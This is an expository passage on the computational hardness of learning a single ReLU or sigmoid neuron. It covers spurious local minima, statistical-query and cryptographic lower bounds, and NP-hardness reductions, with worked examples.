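The construction also depends on the learner using a single neuron. Safran and Shamir kept the same data but replaced the neuron with a two-layer network, which adds up the outputs of m ReLU neurons with adjustable coefficients. The probability that the starting basin contains a point at least as good as the best single neuron is then at least 1 − 2d(3/4)^m, which is 99.8% for d = 100 and m = 40. This probability is high because, in each coordinate, only one of the m neurons needs to start on the right side with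 the right sign for its coefficient. However, the learner becomes improper, since it outputs a network rather than a single neuron.

Larger networks can also have bad local minima, even on data that a network of the same size fits perfectly. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies sums of k ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian inputs and labels generated by a teacher network of the same form. It proves, with computer assistance, that bad local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20 when the learner has as many neurons as the teacher. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent often ended in one, but never when the learner had at least two more neurons than the teacher.

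### Flat regions

A logistic neuron with the square loss has a second problem, flat regions, which Auer and colleagues distinguish from bad local minima. When w·x is far from zero, the output is close to 0 or 1 and barely changes with the weights. The loss is then almost flat, even if the output is completely wrong. This can happen with a single example, so it affects realizable data too.

In the two-example case, the loss at w = 20 is about 0.765 and its slope is less than one millionth. The loss decreases all the way from there to the good minimum near zero, but gradient descent with step size 1 needs about 820,000 steps to get from 20 to 19.

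Normalised gradient descent deals with this by dividing the gradient by its length, so every step covers the same distance however gentle the slope. *Beyond Convexity* (2015) develops a version that estimates the gradient from random examples, and notes that ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size is known to do poorly on plateaus. With steps of length 0.1, the normalised method gets from w = 20 to near the good minimum in about 200 steps. From w = −20, it gets near the bad minimum at −1.57 about as quickly and stays there.

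*Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization* (2021) proves that, for a sigmoid neuron with the square loss, both ordinary gradient descent and a normalised variant approach the global minimum exponentially fast when each label is the true probability of a positive outcome. This result cannot extend to arbitrary labels, because the two examples of Auer and colleagues are counterexamples.

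An inactive ReLU is a more extreme case. Its gradient is exactly zero, so normalisation cannot help. No small change improves the loss there, so if the loss is high, the point counts as a bad local minimum even though it lies on a plateau. For realizable data and a non-decreasing activation, plateaus of this kind are the only possible bad local minima.

To remedy this, Auer and colleagues replaced the square loss with one that is convex in the weights and has zero gradient only at the global minimum.

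### Whether more data removes the minima

The constructions so far use inputs with a single nonzero coordinate and labels chosen to conflict. Auer and colleagues left open whether the number of minima also grows exponentially for natural data. Later work has made progress by assuming more about the data's distribution.

Under a noisy teacher, the true loss has the same shape as in the realizable setting, so bad minima can come only from having too few examples. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) works out how many examples are enough for the loss on the sample to resemble the true loss. It assumes labels of 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 is σ(v·x), and a strictly increasing activation with three bounded derivatives. The inputs have mean zero, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and some spread in every direction.

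Their proof shows that, throughout a ball of radius r, the gradient of the sample loss differs from the true gradient by at most a constant multiple of √(d log n / n), and that the same holds for the second derivatives. When these differences are small enough, the sample loss cannot have an extra minimum. If v is no longer than r/3 and there are at least C·d·log d examples, then with high probability the sample loss has exactly one local minimum in the ball. Gradient descent converges to that minimum exponentially fast from any starting point within 2r/3 of v. The constant C does not depend on d, but it does depend on r, the activation and the inputs.

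With arbitrary labels, the same comparison shows that more data may not remove a bad minimum. Mei and colleagues also prove that if the true loss has well-separated minima and saddle points, each with curvature bounded away from zero, then the sample loss reproduces all of them once the sample is large enough. Their theorem does not cover the leaky ReLU example, which has a kink, but a direct check shows that its sample loss has both minima whenever between 5% and 83% of the examples have input +1. The true share is one half, so a larger sample makes the bad minimum more likely to appear.

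Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, reduced the number of examples needed from a multiple of d log d to a multiple of d, for Gaussian inputs and smooth losses. The label may depend in any way on v·x and independent noise, which is more general than a noisy teacher. The improvement typically requires the true loss to have a single minimizer, which excludes labels like |v·x|. The conclusion is also slightly weaker. Montanari and Saeed expect the minimum to be unique, but they prove only that the expected number of local minima does not grow exponentially and that, as n and d increase, all of them approach the same loss and distance from v.

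They tested the prediction on linear regression with Tukey's loss, which stops growing once an error exceeds a cutoff and so resembles the bounded losses of 1995. For each of 30 data sets in 200 dimensions, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points. When n/d was large enough, all the runs on a data set ended at the same point. Below a fairly sharp threshold in n/d, which depended on the amount of noise, the runs ended far apart.

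Less is known about what happens below such thresholds. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, derived formulas for the number of points with zero gradient when the inputs are Gaussian and a teacher neuron produces the labels. They fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, so the straight-line argument for realizable data does not carry over directly. They left open which activations and ratios n/d make this number exponential. They also pointed out that gradient descent often succeeds far outside the range where anyone can prove that bad minima are absent. Bad minima may be absent over a wider range than the proofs cover, or they may exist but gradient descent may reach them from only a few starting points.

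Tsironis and Moustakas (2025), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, extended the formulas to Gaussian inputs with correlated coordinates, as a model of structure in real data. In one of their cases, which has no teacher, the neuron must output values near 0 on one set of inputs and near 1 on another, and the two sets differ only in their correlations. These formulas help answer the question about natural data only to the extent that a correlated Gaussian resembles such data.

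## Why is it hard to match the best neuron exactly?

Under standard assumptions from complexity theory and cryptography, no algorithm reaches the target OPT + ε for the ReLU in time polynomial in both the dimension d and 1/ε. This is stronger than showing that a bad local minimum traps gradient descent, since another algorithm might avoid that minimum. The result holds even for standard Gaussian inputs, on which gradient descent finds the neuron easily in the realizable setting.

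It is hard to make ε small. For any fixed ε, known algorithms run in time polynomial in d, but the exponent of d grows as ε shrinks. Lower bounds limit how slowly that exponent can grow.

### Sparse parity with noise

The first hardness proof for Gaussian inputs (Goel and colleagues, 2019) starts from a problem called learning sparse parities with noise. Each input is a list of d random signs, +1 or −1. The label is the product, or parity, of the signs at a secret set S of k positions, flipped with some probability η below ½. The task is to find S.

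With d = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets. If η = 0.1, a few hundred examples contain enough information to identify the right one, because it predicts about 90% of the labels and every other set predicts about half. But finding it is hard, because even a set with nine of the ten correct positions predicts the labels no better than chance.

Trying every set takes about d^k steps. The fastest algorithm that Goel and colleagues cite, by Gregory Valiant, takes about d^(0.8k). They assume that every algorithm needs d^Ω(k) steps, where Ω(k) means at least some constant multiple of k.

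### How a ReLU learner would find the secret set

The proof is a reduction that turns any fast learner for ReLUs into a fast algorithm for parities. Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari had done the same for halfspaces in 2014.

The first step turns the inputs into standard Gaussian vectors by multiplying each sign by the absolute value of a fresh standard normal draw. Each product is a standard normal variable with the original sign, so the labels are still noisy parities of the signs in S. The reduction also changes the labels from −1 and +1 to 0 and 1.

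Next, some ReLU must do slightly better on these labels than on coin flips. Take the ReLU with equal weights on the positions in S, zero weights elsewhere and total length 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. Its correlation with the parity is the average of its output times the parity. For k = 2, there are three cases:

- If both inputs are positive, the parity is +1 and the output is large.
- If both are negative, the parity is +1 and the output is 0.
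- If they have opposite signs, the parity is −1, but the inputs partly cancel and the output is small.

The positive contributions outweigh the negative ones, and the correlation is about 0.066.

Goel and colleagues prove that the correlation is at least 2^(−O(k)) when k is 2, 6, 10 and so on, where O(k) means at most a constant multiple of k. They expand the ReLU and the parity in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under the Gaussian. This writes the correlation as a sum, and they show that none of its terms is negative. The first nonzero term alone is about 0.0006 for k = 6 and 0.00002 for k = 10.

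Other values of k do not work directly. When k is a multiple of 4, the correlation is negative. When k is odd and above 1, the correlation is zero, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and neither part correlates with the parity. The part z/2 is a sum of terms that each involve a single position, and no single position correlates with the parity. The part |z|/2 stays the same when every input changes sign, while the parity changes sign because k is odd.

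Suppose a learner outputs a ReLU with loss at most OPT + ε. For each position j, we can delete the j-th coordinate from every input, run the learner on the shortened inputs, and measure the loss of its output on fresh examples.

If j belongs to S, the deleted sign is a fair coin, and the remaining coordinates carry no information about it. The labels are then independent of the inputs, and every ReLU has at least the coin-flip loss of ½ − 1/(4π) ≈ 0.420. If j is not in S, the parity is intact and the ReLU described above has loss

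½ − 1/(4π) − (1 − 2η) · (its correlation with the parity).

For k = 2 without noise, this is 0.354. A learner with ε = 0.03 therefore returns a ReLU with loss at most 0.384 when j is irrelevant and at least 0.420 when j is relevant. After d runs, we know all of S.

For larger k, the gap between the two cases shrinks like 2^(−ck) for some constant c, and ε must shrink with it. A learner with accuracy ε can therefore be used to find parities of size k ≈ log₂(1/ε)/c. If it ran in d^o(log(1/ε)) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than log(1/ε), the reduction would find these parities in d^o(k) steps, which contradicts the assumption. So the learner must take d^Ω(log(1/ε)) steps. At ε = 1/d, this is d^Ω(log d), which grows faster than any polynomial in d.

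### Whether the learner must output a ReLU

As it stands, the reduction works only for proper learners. An improper learner could output the constant ½ for every j. This constant has lower error than every ReLU, as it did for the coin-flip labels in the first section, so the learner would meet its target but we would learn nothing from its output. Goel and colleagues therefore require the output to be a ReLU. They also exclude a bias term, because a ReLU with a bias can also produce the constant ½.

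Keeping the labels at −1 and +1 removes both restrictions, although the labels then leave the range from 0 to 1 that Goel and colleagues assume. On coin-flip labels of this kind, any function h has loss 1 + E[h(x)²], which is at least 1. If the parity is intact, let c be its correlation with the ReLU that has equal weights on S and total length 1. Multiplying those weights by 2c(1 − 2η) gives a loss of

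1 − 2c²(1 − 2η)².

For k = 2 without noise, c is about 0.165 and the loss is 0.945. A loss clearly below 1 now proves that j is not in S, whatever kind of function the learner outputs. The gap depends on the square of the correlation, but squaring 2^(−O(k)) changes only the constant in the exponent.

### Gradient descent and statistical queries

Proving hardness for gradient descent requires no assumption about parities. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm gets information about the data only through queries. For each query, it chooses a bounded function q(x, y) and receives a number within some tolerance τ of the average E[q(x, y)]. Estimating such an average from data takes about 1/τ² examples, so a small tolerance corresponds to a large sample.

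Gradient descent fits this description. For a ReLU, the i-th coordinate of the gradient of the square loss is

2·E[1(w·x > 0) · (w·x) · xᵢ] − 2·E[y · 1(w·x > 0) · xᵢ],

where 1(w·x > 0) equals 1 if w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first average does not involve the labels, and the second is the correlation of the label with a function of x. Two queries per coordinate, or 2d in all, therefore give one approximate gradient step.

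Parities are provably hard for algorithms that use only these two kinds of queries. The parities of two different sets have zero correlation, so the squared correlations of a function g with all the parities add up to at most E[g(x)²]. If E[g(x)²] is 1, at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation with g larger than τ. For all the others, the answer 0 is within the tolerance, so a query can rule out at most 1/τ² sets.

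A theorem of Balázs Szörényi turns this into a lower bound of (sτ² − 1)/2 queries, where s is the number of possible sets. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 1.3 × 10¹¹ queries, even though each answer is as accurate as an average over a trillion examples.

Goel and colleagues then run their reduction with queries in place of examples, and conclude that an SQ algorithm of this kind needs d^Ω(log(1/ε)) queries to reach OPT + ε for the ReLU if the tolerance is one over some polynomial in d and 1/ε. So gradient descent cannot reach the best ReLU in polynomial time, whether or not noisy parities are hard for other algorithms.

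Goel and colleagues call this corollary "unconditional" because it needs no hardness assumption, but it does make an assumption about the gradients. The proof lets every gradient coordinate be wrong by up to 1/poly(d, 1/ε), and the errors can be the least helpful ones within that limit. The theorem therefore does not cover gradient descent with exact averages or stochastic gradient descent, which works from individual examples.

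SQ hardness also does not imply hardness for every algorithm. The parities in this part of the proof have no noise, so Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, finds S from slightly more than d examples, with the signs written as bits and added modulo 2. Elimination is not an SQ algorithm because it combines individual examples exactly. It fails when there is noise, and no comparably fast method is known for that case.

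### Patterns along a single direction

The parity data cannot give a lower bound above d^O(log(1/ε)), since trying every set solves the parity problem in that time. But the best algorithms for the ReLU take time d^poly(1/ε), with a power of 1/ε in the exponent instead of log(1/ε). Two groups independently closed most of this gap for SQ algorithms in June 2020.

In *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020) replaced the parity with a pattern along one hidden direction v. The label is C·f(v·x), where C is a scaling constant and f takes only the values −1 and +1. They chose f to have zero correlation with 1, z, z², …, z^k but nonzero correlation with the ReLU.

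In the simplest case, k = 1, let f(z) be +1 when |z| > 0.674 and −1 otherwise. Each value has probability ½, so f averages to zero, and by symmetry it does not correlate with z. Its correlation with ReLU(z) is about 0.237. With C = 2, every function has loss at least 4 on coin-flip labels of ±2, while the ReLU with weights v has loss 3.55 on the patterned labels. No linear statistic of the data can be used to find v, so a learner has to examine products of pairs of coordinates, of which there are about d²/2.

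In general, every polynomial in x of degree up to k has zero correlation with the labels, and there are about d^(k+1) products of k + 1 coordinates to examine. Guessing a direction hardly helps, because two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d, and the correlation between their labels is at most about (1/√d)^(k+1).

The improvement over parities comes from the ReLU's correlation with f, which falls only like one over a polynomial in k, compared with 2^(−O(k)) for a parity. For a given ε, k can therefore be much larger, growing as a power of 1/ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues do not work out the exponent.

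Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020), in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, proved a similar bound by showing that an agnostic learner for one neuron could be used to train a two-layer network. The training starts with any simple function. Each round subtracts the function's predictions from the labels, uses the learner to find a neuron that correlates with what remains, and mixes that neuron into the function with a small weight. About 1/ε rounds are enough. Earlier work had proved that certain two-layer networks are hard for SQ algorithms to learn, so learning one neuron must be hard for them too.

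The neurons in those hard networks point at equal angles around a hidden plane, and their output weights alternate in sign. This arrangement cancels every polynomial component of low degree. If the activation is a polynomial, a large enough network of this kind cancels completely and no hardness remains. For every other activation, including the ReLU and the sigmoid, some component survives and the argument holds. Polynomial activations are a real exception because a neuron with an activation of degree m is a polynomial of degree m in x, which ordinary least squares can fit in time d^O(m) for every ε.

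Goel and colleagues instead measure error by correlation. Their learner must output a function of bounded size whose correlation with the labels is within ε of the best neuron's. They show how to convert a learner for the square loss into one of this kind for the ReLU, but not for the sigmoid.

### Polynomial regression

The standard way to reach OPT + ε under Gaussian inputs is to fit a polynomial instead of a neuron. For a chosen degree m, the learner finds the polynomial in x₁, …, x_d of degree at most m with the smallest square loss, which is linear regression on all products of up to m coordinates. The learner is improper, but the loss is convex in the coefficients, so local minima are no longer a problem.

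Let σ(v·x) be the best neuron and suppose that some polynomial p of degree m satisfies E[(p(x) − σ(v·x))²] = δ². By the triangle inequality, the square root of p's loss is at most √OPT + δ. The fitted polynomial is at least as good as p apart from sampling error, so its loss is at most

(√OPT + δ)² = OPT + 2δ√OPT + δ².

The required size of m depends on how well polynomials approximate the activation. For a ReLU with weights of length 1, the Hermite expansion gives the following values.

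| Degree m | δ | Coefficients if d = 100 | Loss bound if OPT = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.106 | 5,151 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 4.6 million | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 352 billion | 0.020 |

Even with 352 billion coefficients, the bound is still twice OPT. Progress is slow because the ReLU has a kink, which makes δ² shrink only like m^(−3/2), so the required degree is of order (1/δ)^(4/3). The sigmoid is smooth, so a degree of order log²(1/δ) is enough. At δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, these expressions are 464 for the ReLU and 21 for the sigmoid.

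Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, proved that this degree measures how hard the problem is for correlational algorithms, a large class that may use the labels only by querying averages of the form E[y·g(x)]. If no polynomial of degree below m approximates the neuron to within ε, a correlational algorithm needs either answers accurate to within d^(−Ω(m)) or a number of queries exponential in some power of d.

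The proof uses linear programming to find the hardest labels, the ones closest to the neuron among all labels that have zero correlation with every low-degree polynomial. The dual of this program, an equivalent problem, measures how well low-degree polynomials approximate the neuron. Hard labels therefore exist exactly when polynomial regression of that degree fails.

Gradient descent on the square loss is correlational because the labels enter the gradient only through such averages. This is still true when training a large network instead of a single neuron. Safran and Shamir found that a wider network makes good starting points much more likely, but width does not help gradient descent avoid this bound, at least when the gradients are approximate.

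General SQ algorithms can also make other queries, such as queries about how the inputs are distributed among examples with a particular label. The bound for them is weaker because Diakonikolas and colleagues can show only that the required degree is at least the degree needed for approximation in average absolute error, which is easier than approximation in squared error. The table compares the powers of d in the results, leaving out constant factors.

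| Result | ReLU | Sigmoid | What ε measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020, SQ | (1/ε)^c for some c > 0 | not covered | loss |
| Goel and colleagues, 2020, SQ | (1/ε)^(1/12) | log²(1/ε) | correlation with the labels |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2021, SQ | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | square root of the loss |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2021, correlational | (1/ε)^(4/3) | log²(1/ε) | square root of the loss |
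| Polynomial regression (achieved) | (1/ε)^(4/3) | log²(1/ε) | square root of the loss |

The rows use different error measures, so their exponents are not directly comparable. An extra ε in the square root of the loss adds 2ε√OPT + ε² to the loss. This increase is of order ε when OPT is near 1 but only ε² when OPT is 0. Under the 2021 paper's error measure, correlational algorithms cannot improve on polynomial regression by more than constant factors in the exponent. For general SQ algorithms and the ReLU, a gap remains between 1/ε and (1/ε)^(4/3).

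In March 2026, Pesenti and colleagues called polynomial regression the "de facto only" choice for efficient agnostic learning under distributional assumptions. They lowered the degree it needs for many classifiers, for example from about k²/ε⁴ to about k²/ε² for the sign of a polynomial of degree k. Their theorem covers functions that take only two values, so it does not change the exponents for the ReLU.

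The (1 + δ)·OPT algorithm from the first section is an alternative when the inputs are not exactly Gaussian. If OPT is at most 1, setting δ = ε gives a loss of at most OPT + 2ε, but the exponent is then of order 1/ε³.

Inputs of bounded length are much easier. In 2017 Surbhi Goel, Varun Kanade, Adam Klivans and Justin Thaler gave an algorithm for ReLUs with unit weights and inputs on the unit sphere. It works for every distribution on the sphere and runs in time polynomial in d even when ε is as small as a constant over log d. On the sphere, w·x lies between −1 and 1, and a polynomial of degree about 1/ε approximates the ReLU everywhere on that interval. A kernel method fits the polynomial without listing its coefficients, so the running time is exponential in 1/ε but polynomial in d. This is consistent with the Gaussian lower bounds because a Gaussian input has length about √d. Scaling it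 to length 1 requires multiplying the weights by about √d, which makes the method exponentially slow.

### Hardness from cryptography

SQ bounds leave open the possibility that a different kind of algorithm could learn noisy patterns efficiently, just as Gaussian elimination efficiently learns parities when the labels are noiseless. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) addresses this possibility with a reduction from Learning with Errors, a problem whose presumed hardness is the basis for much of modern cryptography.

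Learning with Errors is the task of telling which of two processes produced a set of labelled data. All arithmetic is modulo some integer q, and the inputs x are uniformly random vectors of d integers. In one case, each label is x·s plus a small random error, where s is a fixed secret vector. In the other, the labels are uniformly random and independent of x. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would distinguish the two cases. The assumption is that, with the errors, no algorithm can do so in time 2^(d^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0, which is only slightly less than exponential in d.

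The reduction turns these examples into Gaussian inputs with labels −1 and +1. In the random case, the labels are independent of the inputs. In the other case, the labels alternate in stripes perpendicular to a hidden vector s. The label is +1 if x·s, rounded down to an integer, is even, and −1 if it is odd. The stripes have width 1/‖s‖, so a longer s gives narrower stripes.

Some ReLU has a correlation of order 1/‖s‖² with this pattern, and rescaling it brings the loss below 1 by an amount of order 1/‖s‖⁴. On independent labels, every function has loss at least 1, so a learner that reaches OPT + ε for a small enough ε can distinguish the two cases, whatever kind of function it outputs. In the usual version of the problem with Gaussian inputs, the secret has length √d, and the gap in loss is so small that the argument would apply only to extremely small ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore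 first convert Learning with Errors into a version with a much shorter secret.

The resulting theorem holds for any constants c > 0 and α < ½. If ε is at most 1/(log d)^(2+c), every algorithm for the ReLU takes time at least

min{ d^Ω((1/(ε log² d))^α), 2^(d^0.99) }.

At ε = 1/(log d)³, the first term is d^Ω((log d)^α), which grows faster than any polynomial in d. The second term is needed because an exhaustive search over weight vectors takes time roughly exponential in d, however small ε is. The theorem does not cover constant ε, and its exponent α < ½ is well below the 4/3 of polynomial regression. The resulting exponent of d is still exponentially larger than the log(1/ε) that came from parities. The paper treats halfspaces and ReLUs, so the evidence above for the sigmoid is limited to SQ algorithms.

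All of these proofs use data on which the best neuron is barely better than always outputting zero. With labels of −1 and +1, the zero function has loss 1 and OPT is just below 1, so the zero function again satisfies a constant-factor guarantee. Multiplying the labels by a small number makes OPT small, but the best neuron's advantage shrinks in the same proportion. The hardness of reaching OPT + ε therefore doesn't rule out polynomial-time algorithms with a constant-factor guarantee. Reaching (1 + δ)·OPT is hard once δ is smaller than the neuron's relative advantage. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that the known schemes for this target, which take time d to a power of 1/δ, have qualitatively the best possible running time.

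## Why can approximation fail when the inputs are arbitrary?

For Gaussian and other log-concave inputs, efficient algorithms reach C·OPT + ε. *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm does so for every input distribution. For every constant C, it rules out polynomial-time statistical query (SQ) algorithms unconditionally, and all other polynomial-time algorithms under an assumption about random equations. Both results apply to proper and improper learners.

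They cover every non-constant activation σ(z) that has a finite limit as z → ∞ or z → −∞. The ReLU qualifies because it is 0 for all negative z, and the sigmoid qualifies because it has finite limits in both directions. The leaky ReLU and the identity σ(z) = z do not qualify.

Before 2022, a result of this kind existed only for the sign function. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) showed that even if the best halfspace misclassifies only a tiny fraction of the examples, an efficient learner cannot do noticeably better than guessing. Earlier lower bounds for improper learners of halfspaces did not even rule out an efficient algorithm that makes only 1.001 times as many errors as the best halfspace.

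### Labels that fit and labels from a coin

The proof turns learning into telling two kinds of data apart. For the ReLU, all labels are 0 or 1. In the first kind, some neuron fits the labels with loss at most a small number ζ. In the second, each label is a fair coin flip, independent of the input.

On coin-flip labels, every function has loss at least ¼. Suppose a learner guarantees a loss of at most 100·OPT + 1/16, and let ζ = 1/1,600. On data of the first kind, the learner's output has loss at most 1/8, so measuring that loss on fresh examples reveals which kind of data the learner received. The same argument works for any other constant in place of 100, with a smaller ζ. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds, no efficient learner has a constant-factor guarantee.

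Here, an efficient learner cannot find a predictor much better than the constant ½, even though some ReLU is nearly perfect. In the hardness proofs for Gaussian inputs, the best ReLU was itself barely better than a constant.

### Hiding a parity in a neuron

The starting point is again the parity of K signs at secret positions, here among n random signs (n is no longer the number of examples). The label is 1 if the parity is +1 and 0 if it is −1. An SQ algorithm needs n^Ω(K) queries, or answers accurate to within n^(−Ω(K)), to distinguish these labels from coin flips. No neuron that takes the n signs as its inputs fits the parity of many signs well, so Diakonikolas and colleagues construct new inputs on which a neuron can fit the labels well.

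The construction uses the fact that a parity depends only on the sum s of the K secret signs. If j of them are negative, then s = K − 2j and the parity is (−1)^j, so the parity flips sign each time s changes by 2.

Diakonikolas and colleagues first truncate the parity, replacing it with a function that equals the parity when |s| ≤ 2t and −1 otherwise. Although s can be as large as K, it is usually of order √K, and by a standard tail bound |s| exceeds 2t with probability at most 2·exp(−2t²/K). The labels still come from the full parity, so the truncated version can be wrong on these rare inputs. These errors are determined by the input and do not average out, so the construction needs the agnostic setting.

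The second step is to write the truncated parity as the activation applied to a polynomial in s. A polynomial of degree O(t) can take any chosen values at the sums inside the band. Outside the band it cannot stay constant, but it can fall towards −∞ on both sides, and the ReLU maps the negative values to 0.

A small case with K = 4 and t = 1 shows how this works. The polynomial 1 − s²/4 is enough:

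| Sum s | Probability | Label | 1 − s²/4 | ReLU of the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ±2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ±4 | 1/8 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The output is wrong only at s = ±4, so the loss is 1/8, half of what any function can achieve on coin flips.

The third step makes the polynomial linear by changing the inputs. Squaring the sum of four signs gives 4 plus twice the sum of their six pairwise products, so 1 − s²/4 equals −½ times the sum of those products. If the learner receives all pairwise products of the n signs as its inputs, the function in the table is an ordinary ReLU neuron with weight −½ on six inputs and 0 on the rest. In general, the new inputs are all products of up to O(t) signs, and the polynomial's coefficients are the neuron's weights.

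The construction needs only small changes for other activations. If σ has a finite limit at −∞, the two labels are that limit and some other value σ(c). The polynomial equals c where the label is σ(c), and is very negative where the label is the limit. For the sigmoid with c = 0, the labels are 0 and ½. In the K = 4 case, applying the sigmoid to the polynomial −5s²/4 gives 0.5, 0.0067 and almost exactly 0 in the three rows of the table. If the finite limit is at +∞ instead, reversing the sign of the weights gives the same result.

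### How long the parity must be

The case K = 4 does not prove hardness. With n = 100 signs, the learner gets 4,950 pairwise products and can try all of the about 3.9 million possible secret sets. A longer parity has more possible sets but also needs a polynomial of higher degree. For K = 8, the polynomial 1 − s²/4 has loss 0.227, hardly better than the 0.25 for coin flips, while a suitable polynomial of degree 6 has loss 0.008.

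Let N be the number of new inputs, which is n^O(t). Hardness must be measured against N, because a learner may take time polynomial in the dimension of the inputs it receives. In terms of N, the lower bound of n^Ω(K) queries becomes

N^Ω(K/t).

This exceeds every polynomial in N only if K/t grows without limit, and the neuron fits almost perfectly only if t²/K is large. So t must be well above √K and well below K.

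Diakonikolas and colleagues choose K = C log n, for a large constant C, and t = ⌈K^(3/4)⌉. Then t²/K is at least √K, and K/t is about K^(1/4). For K = 256, t is 64, K/t is 4, and the sum leaves the band with probability below 10⁻¹³. For K = 10,000, K/t is 10. Since K grows with n, the exponent K/t eventually exceeds any fixed number.

The exponent K^(1/4) grows very slowly. Since log N is of order (log n)^(7/4), the exponent is of order (log N)^(1/7). Trying every secret set takes about n^K steps, which is also N raised to a power of order (log N)^(1/7). These data are therefore only slightly too hard for polynomial-time algorithms, and the proof does not rule out learners whose running time is a little more than polynomial.

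The resulting theorem needs no unproven assumption. To achieve any constant approximation factor, an SQ learner must make more than polynomially many queries in N or request answers with error smaller than 1/p(N) for every polynomial p. The theorem holds even if the absolute values of the best neuron's weights sum to only O(N).

The flat side of the activation is essential to this argument, as a short calculation for the leaky ReLU shows. Suppose σ has slope γ > 0 for negative z and slope 1 for positive z. Every label y then equals σ(z) for exactly one number z, and a learner can compute these numbers and fit them by ordinary linear regression on x. For any weights w,

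γ²·(w·x − z)² ≤ (σ(w·x) − y)² ≤ (w·x − z)².

The regression weights therefore have loss at most OPT/γ² for any input distribution, apart from sampling error. For γ = 0.1, this bound is 100 times OPT, and the factor grows without limit as the leaky ReLU approaches the ReLU. Diakonikolas and colleagues left open exactly which activations make the problem hard, and for which constants.

### Hardness for algorithms of every kind

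The SQ theorem does not cover Gaussian elimination, which finds a noiseless parity quickly. To get a result about all algorithms, Diakonikolas and colleagues start from random K-XOR formulas. A K-XOR formula is a list of equations in n unknown signs. Each equation specifies the product of K of the signs, some possibly negated. If there are many equations and they are completely random, every assignment of signs satisfies only about half of them.

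The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random formula from one in which some assignment satisfies all but a fraction η of the equations. This is assumed for some fixed noise rate η below ½ and some constant b, with the algorithm given n^(b√K·log K) equations for each large constant K.

The reduction turns each equation into an example. The input is a vector of −1s, 0s and 1s that records which unknowns appear in the equation and which are negated, and the right-hand side determines the label. The weights come from the hidden assignment, so the sum of the K signs is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. The three steps above then apply.

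If the noise rate η is 0.1, even the right assignment violates 10% of the equations, so OPT would be about 0.1. Since the loss on coin flips is 0.25, this would rule out only approximation factors below 2.5. Following Daniely, Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore combine L equations into one example and label it by the majority of their parities. With L = 11, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. A larger L makes OPT as small as the proof needs, and L doesn't have to grow with n.

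The learner could also try to memorise the equations. To prevent this, the proof uses a formula with far more equations than the learner has time to read, and tests the learner's output on all of them. If the labels are random, the learner cannot predict the labels it has not seen.

Considerable evidence suggests that random K-XOR formulas are hard, though no one has proved it. Known polynomial-time algorithms need about n^(K/2) equations, far more than the assumption allows when K is large, and *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold* (2025) still gives this figure. Daniely lists proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail with fewer equations. These families include the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful system of convex relaxations. *End-to-end quantum algorithms for tensor problems* (2025) notes that cryptographers also rely on the hardness of this problem,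 which they call sparse learning parity with noise.

The failure of these families is not conclusive. In *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026) found specially structured instances of noisy K-XOR that are easy, even though their equations are spread out in the way that usually defeats sum-of-squares methods. These instances are not random formulas, so they do not refute the assumption. The proof also does not use the exponential time hypothesis, a different assumption about hard problems. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved that hypothesis (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

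Under a stronger assumption, with K = log n and less noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues also rule out approximation factors that grow faster than any power of the logarithm of the dimension. This result requires the activation to approach its limit reasonably quickly, as the ReLU, the sigmoid and most other common activations do.

### Why NP-hardness covers only proper learners

Finding good weights for one neuron on an arbitrary training set is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most researchers believe is impossible. Síma (2002), in *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard*, proved this hardness for the logistic sigmoid, even when the total squared error is allowed to exceed the minimum by 1. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, proved NP-hardness for the ReLU.

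The ReLU proof encodes the set cover problem, which asks whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element. The neuron has one weight for each set and two additional weights, a and b. For a tiny number e, the training examples ask for

- ReLU(a) = 1,
- ReLU(a + the weights of all sets that contain the element) = 0, for each element,
- ReLU(b) = e, repeated k + 1 times, and
- ReLU(b + the weight of the set) = e, for each set.

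Given a cover with k sets, let a = 1 and b = e, and give each chosen set weight −1 and every other set weight 0. All the examples then fit except the last one for each chosen set, where the output is 0 instead of e, so the total squared error is k·e². Manurangsi and Reichman prove that an error this small is possible only if k sets suffice, so a fast training algorithm would solve set cover.

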